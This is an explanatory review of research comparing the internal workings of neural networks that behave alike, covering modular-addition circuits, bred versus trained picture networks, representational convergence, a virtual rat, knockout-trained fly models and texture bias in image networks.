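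This is a small study by one researcher, using one type of small network and the easiest of the standard image collections. It also doesn't show how much the order of learning itself matters. The controls vary the labels, the length of training and the type of unit, but none replaces the reversed order with a trivial early difference, such as a new shuffle of the same images. The BERT runs differed only in such a shuffle and in the starting weights of one small layer, so an equally trivial difference might have just as large an effect here.

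### Two ways to add on a clock face

CKA shows that two networks arrange information differently, but not whether they follow different steps. Researchers have worked out the steps networks follow for one simple task, addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. For example, a clock uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

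In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so one can test a network on all of them. Two networks that get every sum right have no unfamiliar sums left on which their answers could differ. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found that such networks reach the answer in different ways.

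Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With p = 12, this gives an ordinary clock face with 30° between neighbours. Measuring angles from 0 puts 3 at 90° and 10 at 300°.

The first method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, is called the clock. It adds the angles. For 10 + 3 this gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, and to add two angles A and B in this form it has to multiply coordinates:

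cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The second method, the pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which needs no such multiplication. For 10 and 3, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, the midpoint lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 lies on that line, and every other answer has its own line. The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

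The network still has to treat the two ends of a line as the same answer. It can do this by doubling the angle, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, and both point to 1. It can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always close to cos 2t. For the sum 10 + 3, this approximation gives a direction of 27° instead of 30°, and the closest hour is still 1.

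Each method ends with a score for every possible answer c, and the network chooses the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it affects how far that answer scores above the others.

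| Sum (modulo 12) | Direction of midpoint | Doubled | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 195° | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 195° | 30° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | none | none | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it doesn't distinguish the two sums, whose answers are 8 and 10. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained avoid this failure partly because their circles have 59 numbers, an odd count, so no two are exactly opposite. They also use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

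When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles still got every sum right. Each formula also fit its own kind of network better. On each isolated circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for only 75%.

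Which method a network learns depends on its design. A transformer has a part called attention, which can multiply one input by another, and other layers that can easily produce absolute values. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found a sharp boundary below which networks mostly learned the pizza method and above which they mostly learned the clock method. Some networks combined the two. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

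### Whether the clock and the pizza are the same

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, an ancient result which implies that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its value modulo 12. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, first divide each by 3. The remainders are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing by 4 instead gives remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

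A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, which works for any p. A typical first-layer unit responds in a wave as one counts around the circle, and is active only when the right answer belongs to a certain group of numbers. The numbers in the group are close together if one counts around the circle in steps of a suitable size, whereas in the theorem they would be exactly equivalent. Units with other step sizes pick out other groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. They prove that the number of different step sizes a network needs for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of p. They trained clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention on many values of p and found the same slow growth.

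They also tested the description by replacing the real units with ideal waves in plain networks with up to four layers, and the networks still answered every sum correctly. The common description fits the first layer of all these networks well, but in the later layers of transformers they had to add a more complicated term to the simple waves.

Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. At Marr's computational level, the clock and the pizza are identical, since they give the same answer to every sum. They are also the same at the level of overlapping groups. They differ only in how the network combines the coordinates of its two inputs, either by multiplying them or by averaging them and taking absolute values. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different ways of storing the data. The question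 of where to draw the line between settings and design also came up with the crab circuits.

But a match at a more abstract level is easier to achieve and predicts less. The description in terms of overlapping groups explains why both networks can add and why both need several circles. It doesn't explain why the pizza network, when reduced to one circle, fails on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle, while the clock network doesn't. Anyone who claims an internal match should therefore specify both the level and the interventions under which the two systems should still behave alike.

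### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that do arithmetic can be analysed exactly, but internal differences are easier to see in networks that produce pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture comes from its own small network, which takes the position of a point and gives the colour there. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then produced new pictures by changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding units or connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

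Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that draws the skull into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to match the colour of the first network's picture at every point. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The resulting skull looks identical. They compare the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that learned to imitate the brain's outputs, though they call the analogy imperfect.

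Every unit inside these networks also has a value at every point, so one can draw each unit as a picture. In the bred network, the pictures are symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks with a lot of fine detail unrelated to skulls, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

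Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. In the bred network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth and changing another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. They chose examples that showed each network at its best, and also published all the others.

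Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, because it handles one regularity (the symmetry) in separate pieces, and entangled, because features that ought to vary separately interfere with each other. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed target usually produces such internals, even in very large networks. As possible evidence, they mention that the 2020 language model GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. Later models could add up the animals too, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network's skull image also has no visible faults, despite the network's fractured internals.

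The trained network may contain the same tidy features spread across many units, so that no single unit shows them. Braun and colleagues' elephant shows how easily this can happen. Kumar and colleagues checked for it by looking at combinations of units and by shifting all the weights together in random directions, which doesn't depend on how the features are divided among units. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still broke up.

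How this difference affects behaviour is less clear. The two networks give the same output for every input, and the trained one goes wrong only when somebody changes its weights. Further learning also changes weights, and Kumar and colleagues infer that a fractured network would learn new things less well, but the skull networks don't test this directly. The bred network unsurprisingly varies in ways that make sense to people, since people selected its ancestors from among variations for many generations. A network whose image was ruined by every small change would have left few attractive descendants.

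Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning was decisive. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and a face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also came before it, so later features could build on both. The breeding method alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Woolley and Stanley used the same type of evolution in 2011 with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

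Work in 2026 has made gradient descent seem less likely to be the cause of disorderly internals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly internals for Picbreeder images, but only in networks with a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can look at images, and they also bred a skull. The skull changed fairly smoothly when the weights changed, but its network was not divided neatly enough for one to open and close the mouth or the eyes separately.

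In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found a way to push gradient descent towards tidier solutions. They trained a helper network to compress the main network's internal activity, and trained the main network both to draw a butterfly and to make that activity easy to compress. The main network drew nearly the same picture as a network trained without the helper, but its units matched the butterfly's symmetry much better. The only evidence for this is from looking at pictures of the units. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the skulls.

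The same team has a more measurable result on division modulo 97. A network trained in the usual way learned its training examples within 1,000 steps, but it got almost none of the held-out examples right for tens of thousands more and took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% on them. With the helper, the typical network reached 99% in about a twelfth as many steps. In this case at least, encouraging regular internals also helped a network generalise.

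### Evidence that capable networks grow alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, even when their designs and training data differ. They expect the networks to approach a shared statistical model of the world, and they name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

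Huh and colleagues' main measurement compares which pictures two networks treat as similar. For each picture, they find its "neighbours", the ten other pictures to which a network responds most similarly, and count how many of these are also neighbours in the second network. The score is the average share in common, from 0 to 1. They applied a measure of this kind to 78 image networks and found that those which solved more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another, while weak networks differed in many ways. They then compared image networks with language models, giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image networks, although it had processed only words.

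The agreement is far from complete. The highest score between an image network and a language model was about 0.16, which means that they shared between one and two of ten neighbours on average. Unrelated networks would share only about 0.1 of a neighbour in a set of 1,024 pictures, so the two certainly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 is high.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger language models reconverge faster fits the second reason. The first may explain why the networks for addition and the skull could differ so much internally, since each had only one task. By the same argument, a copy that learned everything a driver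 does, on and off the road, could differ from the driver in fewer ways than a copy that learned only when to brake. Huh and colleagues also accept that networks with access to different information can't converge completely, and that specialised networks may not converge at all.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Similarity scores such as CKA rise when networks have more units per layer, even if their activity is unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects make them look more alike regardless of what they have learned.

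To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave the scores that chance alone produces, and they counted only the similarity beyond that. For CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the steady rise with size disappeared. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks are increasingly similar in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

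*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that ability and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by comparing neighbours, and adds that nobody agrees on what the shared representation would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that if two things usually occur together, as pedestrians and the lit brake lamp do, a similarity score can't show which of them a network's activity represents. One would still have to test them separately, for example by covering the lamp.

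## Networks that imitate a rat and a courting fly

Researchers can't read everything inside an animal as they can with an artificial network, but they can record some of its neurons while it behaves, and in some species they can switch off all the cells of a chosen type. Two studies from 2024 used these methods to check networks that imitate animals. One network moves a simulated rat's body the way real rats moved, and the other predicts how a male fruit fly chases a female and sings to her. Both networks developed activity resembling that of real neurons, though neither was trained on neural recordings. The fly study also trained the same network in several ways, which helps to show what kind of behavioural data makes a copy's internals more like the original's.

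### From film to forces

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, copied the movements of seven rats filmed by six cameras in a circular arena one metre across. Electrodes recorded 843 cells in the motor cortex of three rats. In another three, they recorded 1,249 cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. The seventh rat's electrodes picked up no usable cells. The film and neural recordings from the other six total 607 hours.

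Software located 23 points on the rat's body in three dimensions, 50 times a second. Another program fitted a model skeleton to these points, which gave the angle of every joint. The skeleton has the bone lengths and weight distribution of a real rat and moves in a physics simulator, which calculates the effects of gravity, friction and contact with the ground. The network controls the skeleton by applying turning forces at 38 places along the body.

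The film shows how the rats moved but not the forces that moved them, so there were no recorded forces for the network to predict. It learned by trial and error instead, a method called reinforcement learning. The network tried out forces on the simulated body and received a higher reward the more closely the resulting movement followed the real one. One part of the reward was

exp(−100 d²)

where d is the distance along the floor between the simulated rat's centre of mass and the real rat's. This equals 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Other parts compared the speeds of the joints, the positions of the extremities and the orientation of the body, and a penalty discouraged large forces.

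At each step the network received the current state of the simulated body and, in most versions, the real rat's poses over the next tenth of a second. The network's encoder compressed the upcoming movement into 60 numbers, and its decoder combined these with the state of the body to produce the forces. Engineers call this an inverse dynamics model, because it works backwards from a desired movement to the forces that would cause it. The same movement can require quite different forces, depending on the state of the body. For example, raising the head takes more force if it is already moving downwards.

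The network trained on about 840 five-second clips, or roughly 70 minutes of film. It then imitated the full 607 hours, almost none of which it had trained on, and followed the new movements closely. Most of its error came from the body's position drifting gradually. Whenever the simulated rat strayed too far from the real one, the program put it back in the right pose.

This set-up limits what the copy can show. The resets kept the network's inputs within its training distribution, so the comparison with real neurons covers only moments when the copy was already behaving much like the rat. The network also always received the rat's next movements, so it copies how a rat carries out a movement but not how a rat decides to make one.

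### Comparing the network with the rats' neurons

Aldarondo's team tried to predict how often each neuron fired in each fiftieth of a second. They made some predictions from measurements of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, the speeds of body parts or the forces at the joints, and others from the activity of one layer of the network while it imitated the same movement. They fitted each prediction on part of the recording and tested it on the rest, using 732 neurons from the striatum and 769 from the motor cortex.

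Among the movement measurements, the rat's pose predicted the neurons' activity best. The network's activity predicted it better than pose did in both regions, and the first layer of the decoder gave the best predictions. Aldarondo and colleagues report the size of this advantage for each neuron rather than as a single figure, but it held for most of the neurons they could predict. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the network, because the movement measurements came from the real rat and the network was moving a body that didn't follow the rat perfectly.

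They also compared representational similarity across 100 categories of behaviour, including kinds of walking, rearing, grooming and sniffing. The network was again closer to both brain regions than the movement measurements were. Networks that imitated better also resembled the brain more. Differences in average reward accounted for 51% of the variation in similarity for one region and 44% for the other.

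Differences in pose could explain this result. A network that imitates badly puts its body in different poses from the rat's, so its activity would fit the rat's neurons less well whatever steps it used. The result therefore may not show that a closer behavioural match brings a closer internal match.

It is also less obvious than it seems what the network adds to the movement measurements. Aldarondo and colleagues point out that some combination of these measurements ought to predict the neurons just as well, because the network itself computes its activity from the rat's movements. The network supplies one particular combination, learned by having to move a body. To find out whether a network trained for another purpose would do as well, they used the virtual rat's movements to train two alternatives:

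| Control scheme | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | Current state and desired movement | Forces |
| Forward model | Current state and forces | Next state |
| Sequential model | Recent states | Future states |

Neither alternative predicted individual neurons better than the inverse model, and both matched the pattern of similarities less well. This favours the idea that these brain regions help work out the forces a movement needs. Aldarondo and colleagues caution that the two alternatives learned directly from examples instead of by trial and error, which may itself have changed their internal activity. They add that a real brain probably combines several schemes, and that activity of this kind could also serve learning. The study did not silence any of the rats' neurons, so it shows that the neurons and the network's units are active in similar patterns,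 but not that they affect movement in the same way.

The simulated rat also let researchers study randomness in a controller. The encoder gives an average and a spread for each of its 60 numbers, then draws each value at random from that range. According to the minimal intervention principle, a good controller should suppress random variation where it would spoil the movement and tolerate it elsewhere. For instance, a rat standing on its hind legs can probably tolerate more variation in its forepaws than in its hips.

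To see how this randomness affected the forces, the researchers drew 50 sets of values at each moment and ran the decoder on each. The pattern of variation depended so strongly on the behaviour that they could tell what the virtual rat was doing from the spreads alone. They then made all the spreads equal, or swapped the large ones with the small ones, while keeping the total noise the same. Either change made the virtual rat imitate less well and need more resets, as the principle predicts.

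In the real rats, the variability of the neurons changed between behaviours in a pattern that resembled the network's spreads. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The researchers couldn't replay the same moment 50 times in a rat, so they measured how much each neuron's firing varied over a second, during which the rat was also moving. Neurons that fire more also usually vary more, so some of the resemblance may only reflect the similarity in average activity.

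### How much the body explains

Apart from anything the network learned, it and the rats make the same movements and have bodies of nearly the same proportions. Either similarity might produce similar activity in two systems that work by different steps.

To test whether the body matters, Aldarondo and colleagues trained new networks to control altered bodies. Some bodies had between half and twice the normal mass, and others had a heavier or lighter head but the same total mass. The networks had to imitate the same movements using different forces. Many of them predicted the neurons less well, and a few also matched the pattern of similarities less well. So some of the match seems to depend on learning to move a body like a rat's. But many of these networks also imitated the movements less well, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the wrong forces and the wrong movements.

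The design of the network seems to have mattered less. Aldarondo and colleagues tried decoders with and without memory, and decoders that output either forces or desired joint positions. Some imitated better than others, but all gave broadly the same results when compared with the neurons. If different designs match the brain in much the same way, the match probably comes mostly from the task they share. In Marr's terms, this is evidence about the computational level, which is what the brain regions work out, but only weak evidence about the steps they use.

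Researchers can also learn a good deal about neurons from a simulated body without comparing the neurons with a network that controls it. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such simulations, describes work by DeWolf and colleagues with a simulated mouse forelimb that has 50 muscles. They replayed recorded movements in the limb, calculated the muscle activity and joint forces, and found that activity in the mouse's cortex was related to posture and to the muscles.

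A stronger test would be whether a network still matches the neurons in conditions it wasn't trained on. Another review, *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), describes a related model that predicted neural activity in unseen conditions, so this kind of match can extend at least somewhat beyond the training distribution.

### Newer virtual animals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, turned the method into open software that runs on a single graphics processor. They applied it to the rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and the arm of a mouse. Their virtual rat learned from five-second clips but could follow much longer recordings, and about 83% of its runs lasted more than two minutes before a reset. When trained on around 100 clips, or eight minutes of film, it imitated new movements nearly as well as those in the training clips.

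Unlike in the earlier study, changing the mass of this virtual rat's head barely affected how closely it followed the recordings. A copy's movements may therefore not reveal that its body is somewhat wrong.

Zhang and colleagues state that different signals can produce the same movement. Suppose the muscle that bends an elbow pulls with a force of 5 and the muscle that straightens it pulls with a force of 3. If both act on the joint with equal leverage, forces of 12 and 10 would turn it just as much. The arm with the tenser muscles would be stiffer, so a sudden push would move it less, but film of undisturbed movement wouldn't show the difference. The rat models have motors at the joints instead of muscles, so they leave out the choice between such pairs of forces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recording the muscles' electrical activity, or the forces of the feet on the ground, would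 narrow the possibilities.

They also tested the virtual rat without a recorded movement to follow. They kept the trained decoder fixed and trained a new network to send it instructions for moving at a set speed. The resulting footsteps closely resembled those of real rats, while a network that learned the same task from scratch moved with an unnatural jitter. But the virtual rat with the trained decoder couldn't go faster than about 0.6 metres a second, while the one trained from scratch reached 2 metres a second. The training clips contained little movement above 0.6 metres a second, and real rats can run much faster, so the network with the trained decoder moved like a rat only at speeds similar to those in its training.

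Without a recording to follow, a virtual rat can also get stuck in one kind of behaviour. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) explains that an earlier method mostly learns to continue whatever movement is under way. The study adds another network that learns the range of movements real rats make from each pose. When the virtual rat picked movements at random from this range, its behaviour was about as varied as in the real recordings, and adding more noise made it more varied than that. This virtual rat can change behaviour on its own, whereas the 2024 rat could only follow the changes in a recording.

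In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a network without training it to imitate a rat. They based its structure on what biologists know about the spinal cord circuits that control walking, fixed the connections that generate the rhythm, and trained the rest to move a virtual rat at different speeds. The virtual rat walked naturally and changed gait as it sped up. Removing particular types of cell from the simulation changed its gait in ways already known from animal experiments. This match under intervention came largely from wiring that the researchers specified by hand, whereas the fly study tried to get such a match from behaviour.

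### Silencing cells in courting flies

A male fruit fly chases a female, following her mainly by sight, and sings to her by vibrating a wing. Information from his eyes reaches the central brain through a bottleneck of cells that fall into distinct types. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) studied a group of these cells with 57 known types. They used genetic methods to stop one type at a time from passing on signals, and did this for 23 types (two of the 23 were pairs of types that they could only silence together). They then recorded the movements and song of 459 males, each with a female, including 75 control males with nothing silenced.

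Some effects were easy to see. Males without working LC10a cells often failed to start chasing, while males without LC6 cells chased more persistently and stayed closer. But no single cell type was essential. Silencing LC10a increased the average distance between male and female by about 1 millimetre, whereas blindness increased it by 4.8 millimetres in another strain of flies.

The network receives ten images, covering the last third of a second, that reconstruct roughly what the male saw of the female. From these it predicts his forward, sideways and turning speeds and the probability of each of three kinds of song. All the information must pass through a middle layer of only 23 units, one for each type of neuron that the researchers silenced.

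At the start of training, the researchers arbitrarily assigned each unit to a cell type. When a training example came from a fly with one type silenced, they set the corresponding unit to zero, and the network had to predict that fly's behaviour with the remaining 22. They call this knockout training. Suppose only one cell type signals how large the female appears to the male. Flies with that type silenced would act as if her size made no difference. If any of the other 22 units carried her size, the network would tend to use it and predict these flies badly. Training therefore pushes information about size into the unit that is set to zero for them.

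A simpler network shows why this works. Suppose it has eight internal units with activities h₁ to h₈, and its output is their weighted sum:

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈h₈

Somebody who observes only y can divide it among the eight units in endlessly many ways. Silencing the third unit removes one term, so for the same input the output becomes

y − w₃h₃

The difference between the two outputs is the third unit's contribution. If the output falls from 10 to 7, the contribution was 3. That could come from an activity of 3 with a weight of 1, or an activity of −1 with a weight of −3, so the scale and sign of the activity remain unknown. If the unit's weight is close to zero, silencing it barely changes the output and reveals almost nothing about its activity.

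Cowley and colleagues tested this on an artificial network of this kind, where they knew the right answer. A second network trained with knockouts reproduced the activity of most of the original's units, and did far better than a network trained on the same outputs without knockouts. It failed on two units that hardly affected the output. In another test, the original had 16 units, but the researchers silenced only eight of them. The copy learned most of those eight but none of the others, and it couldn't predict what would happen when one of the others was silenced.

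### Predicting behaviour and neurons

On moments held back from training, the fly network predicted the forward speed of control males with an R² of 0.50 and their sideways speed with an R² of 0.17. These scores are modest partly because the network predicts speed frame by frame, 30 times a second, and always produces the same output for the same images, while a real fly's behaviour varies. It predicted the average effects of silencing much better. Across the 23 types, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the real flies' average forward speeds and at 0.87 with how often they produced one kind of song.

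A much simpler model, using only the male's own recent movements, predicted his forward speed better than the network did. It reached an R² above 0.6 because a fly moving fast in one frame is usually moving fast in the next. It had no information about the female, so it couldn't explain how the male responds to her. Like the copy that brakes when the dashboard lamp is lit, it predicts the next action well from a by-product of the previous one.

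The researchers then used a microscope to record the activity of five of the 23 cell types in other males. Each male walked on a floating ball with his head fixed in place and watched a spot or an artificial female on a screen. For each type, the researchers compared the cells' response with the activity of the assigned unit, using a noise-corrected R². This measure ignores the part of a response that varies randomly between showings, so 1 means perfect prediction of the repeatable part. The average for the artificial female was about 0.35. This agreement is imperfect but notable, because the researchers had trained the network only on behaviour and assigned its units to cell types arbitrarily.

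### The same network without knockouts

The network's 23-unit layer might have produced this agreement by itself, so the most informative results come from control networks. Cowley and colleagues trained the same design on the same data without setting any units to zero. In another version, they set a unit to zero just as often but chose it at random. They repeated each of the three kinds of training, including the original, ten times, with the same sets of starting weights and orders of examples for each kind.

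The three kinds of network were similarly good at predicting forward speed from moment to moment. Knockout training did significantly better than training without knockouts in only five of the ten runs, and better than training with random silencing in eight. These scores alone give little reason to prefer one kind of network.

The networks' internal units differed more. When each unit had to predict its own cell type, knockout training gave significantly better predictions than either control (p < 0.002 over all ten runs). The control networks also varied more between random starts. For LC17 and LC18, which the researchers show in detail, the average correlation between the responses of different control networks was at most 0.24. Networks trained with knockouts had significantly more consistent responses for almost every cell type. Their predictions of how silencing each unit would change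 the fly's behaviour were also more consistent.

The advantage disappeared under a more lenient comparison, in which the researchers fitted a weighted sum of all 23 units to the neural recordings from each cell type, instead of using only its assigned unit. The noise-corrected R² rose from about 0.35 to about 0.65, but the control networks did about as well. All three kinds of training had put similar information into the layer, but knockout training changed which unit carried which part of it, and therefore whether silencing a unit had the same effect as silencing the corresponding cells.

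The rat study used fitted weighted sums of this kind to predict the activity of the rats' neurons. The braking example also used such a fit, and both the network that braked for pedestrians and the one that braked for the lamp got a perfect score. So the higher figure for the fly, 0.65, is weaker evidence of an internal match than the lower one. Even a network with random weights predicted the fly's neurons to some extent after this fitting. The 0.65 may also overstate the match, because the researchers fitted the weights on some moments of a sequence and tested them on other moments of the same sequence. Weights fitted on one kind of sequence did worse on another.

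These results support the view that behaviour under intervention constrains a copy's internals more than ordinary behaviour does. All three kinds of network trained on the same flies, including those with silenced cells, but only knockout training used the information about which cells were silenced in each fly and linked those cells to a particular unit. More hours of film without that information would probably not have aligned the units with the cells, because the control networks could already predict behaviour nearly as well without that alignment. Ordinary records of people's actions almost never contain such information.

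### What the fly network leaves open

The internal match is partly built in, because Cowley and colleagues gave the network a bottleneck where anatomy shows the fly's brain has one. Knockout training then only had to match the units in the bottleneck to the fly's cells. The layers before and after it are general-purpose and have no counterpart in the fly, and the network lacks the connections that the fly's cells have with one another. The study therefore supports an internal match only at the bottleneck.

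The neural recordings cover only five of the 23 types, and the network was clearly wrong about one of them, LC12, on which the ten training runs also disagreed. The researchers based their main results on the run that best predicted both behaviour and neural activity, so 0.35 is probably higher than a typical run's score. But the flies under the microscope weren't courting, so their cells may have responded differently from those of the flies in the training data.

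In the network, many cell types act together during courtship, each responding to several features of the female and affecting several parts of the male's behaviour. A wiring diagram of a fly's brain is consistent with this. Of the cell types that send signals to the bottleneck, 60% connect to at least two of the types in the study, and of those that receive signals from the bottleneck, 56% receive them from at least two. However, the diagram comes from a female, so it may lack connections that matter for courtship.

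Cowley and colleagues also used the network to predict the effect of silencing several types at once, which is difficult to do in real flies. Checking these predictions would be a harder test than any so far. The network's behavioural tests stayed within the training distribution, even for silencing, because they used flies with the same types silenced, one at a time, as the flies in its training data.

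## Image networks that label pictures as people do

Image networks are easier to test outside their training distribution than a network that imitates a fly, because researchers can distort a picture however they like and compare how people and networks label the result. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures labelled with 1,000 categories. Training uses the same loss as in the driving example, with a picture as the situation and a person's label as the action, so the network imitates how a crowd of people names things.

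Many networks now label ordinary photographs as accurately as people do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared several hundred networks with people who had labelled the same ImageNet pictures. Of these networks, 111 were about as accurate as the people and four were more accurate. But a network can label a cat correctly without using the features that people use.

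### A cat with an elephant's skin

In most photographs, an object's shape and texture suggest the same label. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by repainting a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Nearly all the rest went to "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan", and almost none to any kind of cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that on pictures like this, people go by shape about 95% of the time, while networks such as ResNet-50 go by texture 70–80% of the time.

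Like the lamp on the dashboard, texture predicts the right answer in the training examples but fails when someone separates it from the thing it usually accompanies. When Geirhos and Michaelis retrained a network of the same design on repainted pictures, it learned to rely on shape instead, so the reliance on texture came at least partly from the data.

Later work has cast doubt on how researchers measure this preference. The usual score is

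shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where the two numbers count the pictures that a network labels by shape and by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one which recognises 80% and 20%. The original test pictures are also hard to make out. People often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. ImageNet networks of ResNet-50's general type, called convolutional networks, recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could choose any of the 1,000 labels. With clearer pictures, the figures were 46% and 63%. These networks still did better with texture, but the difference was much less lopsided.

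*Visual Anagrams* describes another problem with the score. Removing the texture from the background but not the object raised an ordinary network's shape score as much as retraining on repainted pictures did. So the size of the preference is uncertain, though there is little doubt about its direction.

Researchers are still finding ways to reduce image networks' reliance on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding an image network's training with language makes the network rely markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift when training imitates how children's eyesight develops. That study used the old shape-bias score, which can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures.

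### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A person and a network that are right equally often may still fail on different pictures. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network are each right about 80% of the pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, then κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

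In 2018, people were far better than networks at naming distorted pictures. Networks have since improved, but many newer ones learned from huge collections of web pictures, including plenty of blurred and noisy ones, so the old tests are no longer out of distribution for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it up into bent vertical lines. They asked 19 people to sort the distorted pictures into 16 categories and tested 58 networks on the same task.

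The best networks matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, although people did better than every network on the strongest vertical lines. But error consistency between networks and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older, less accurate networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks reach high accuracy by using cues that people don't, probably including the background.

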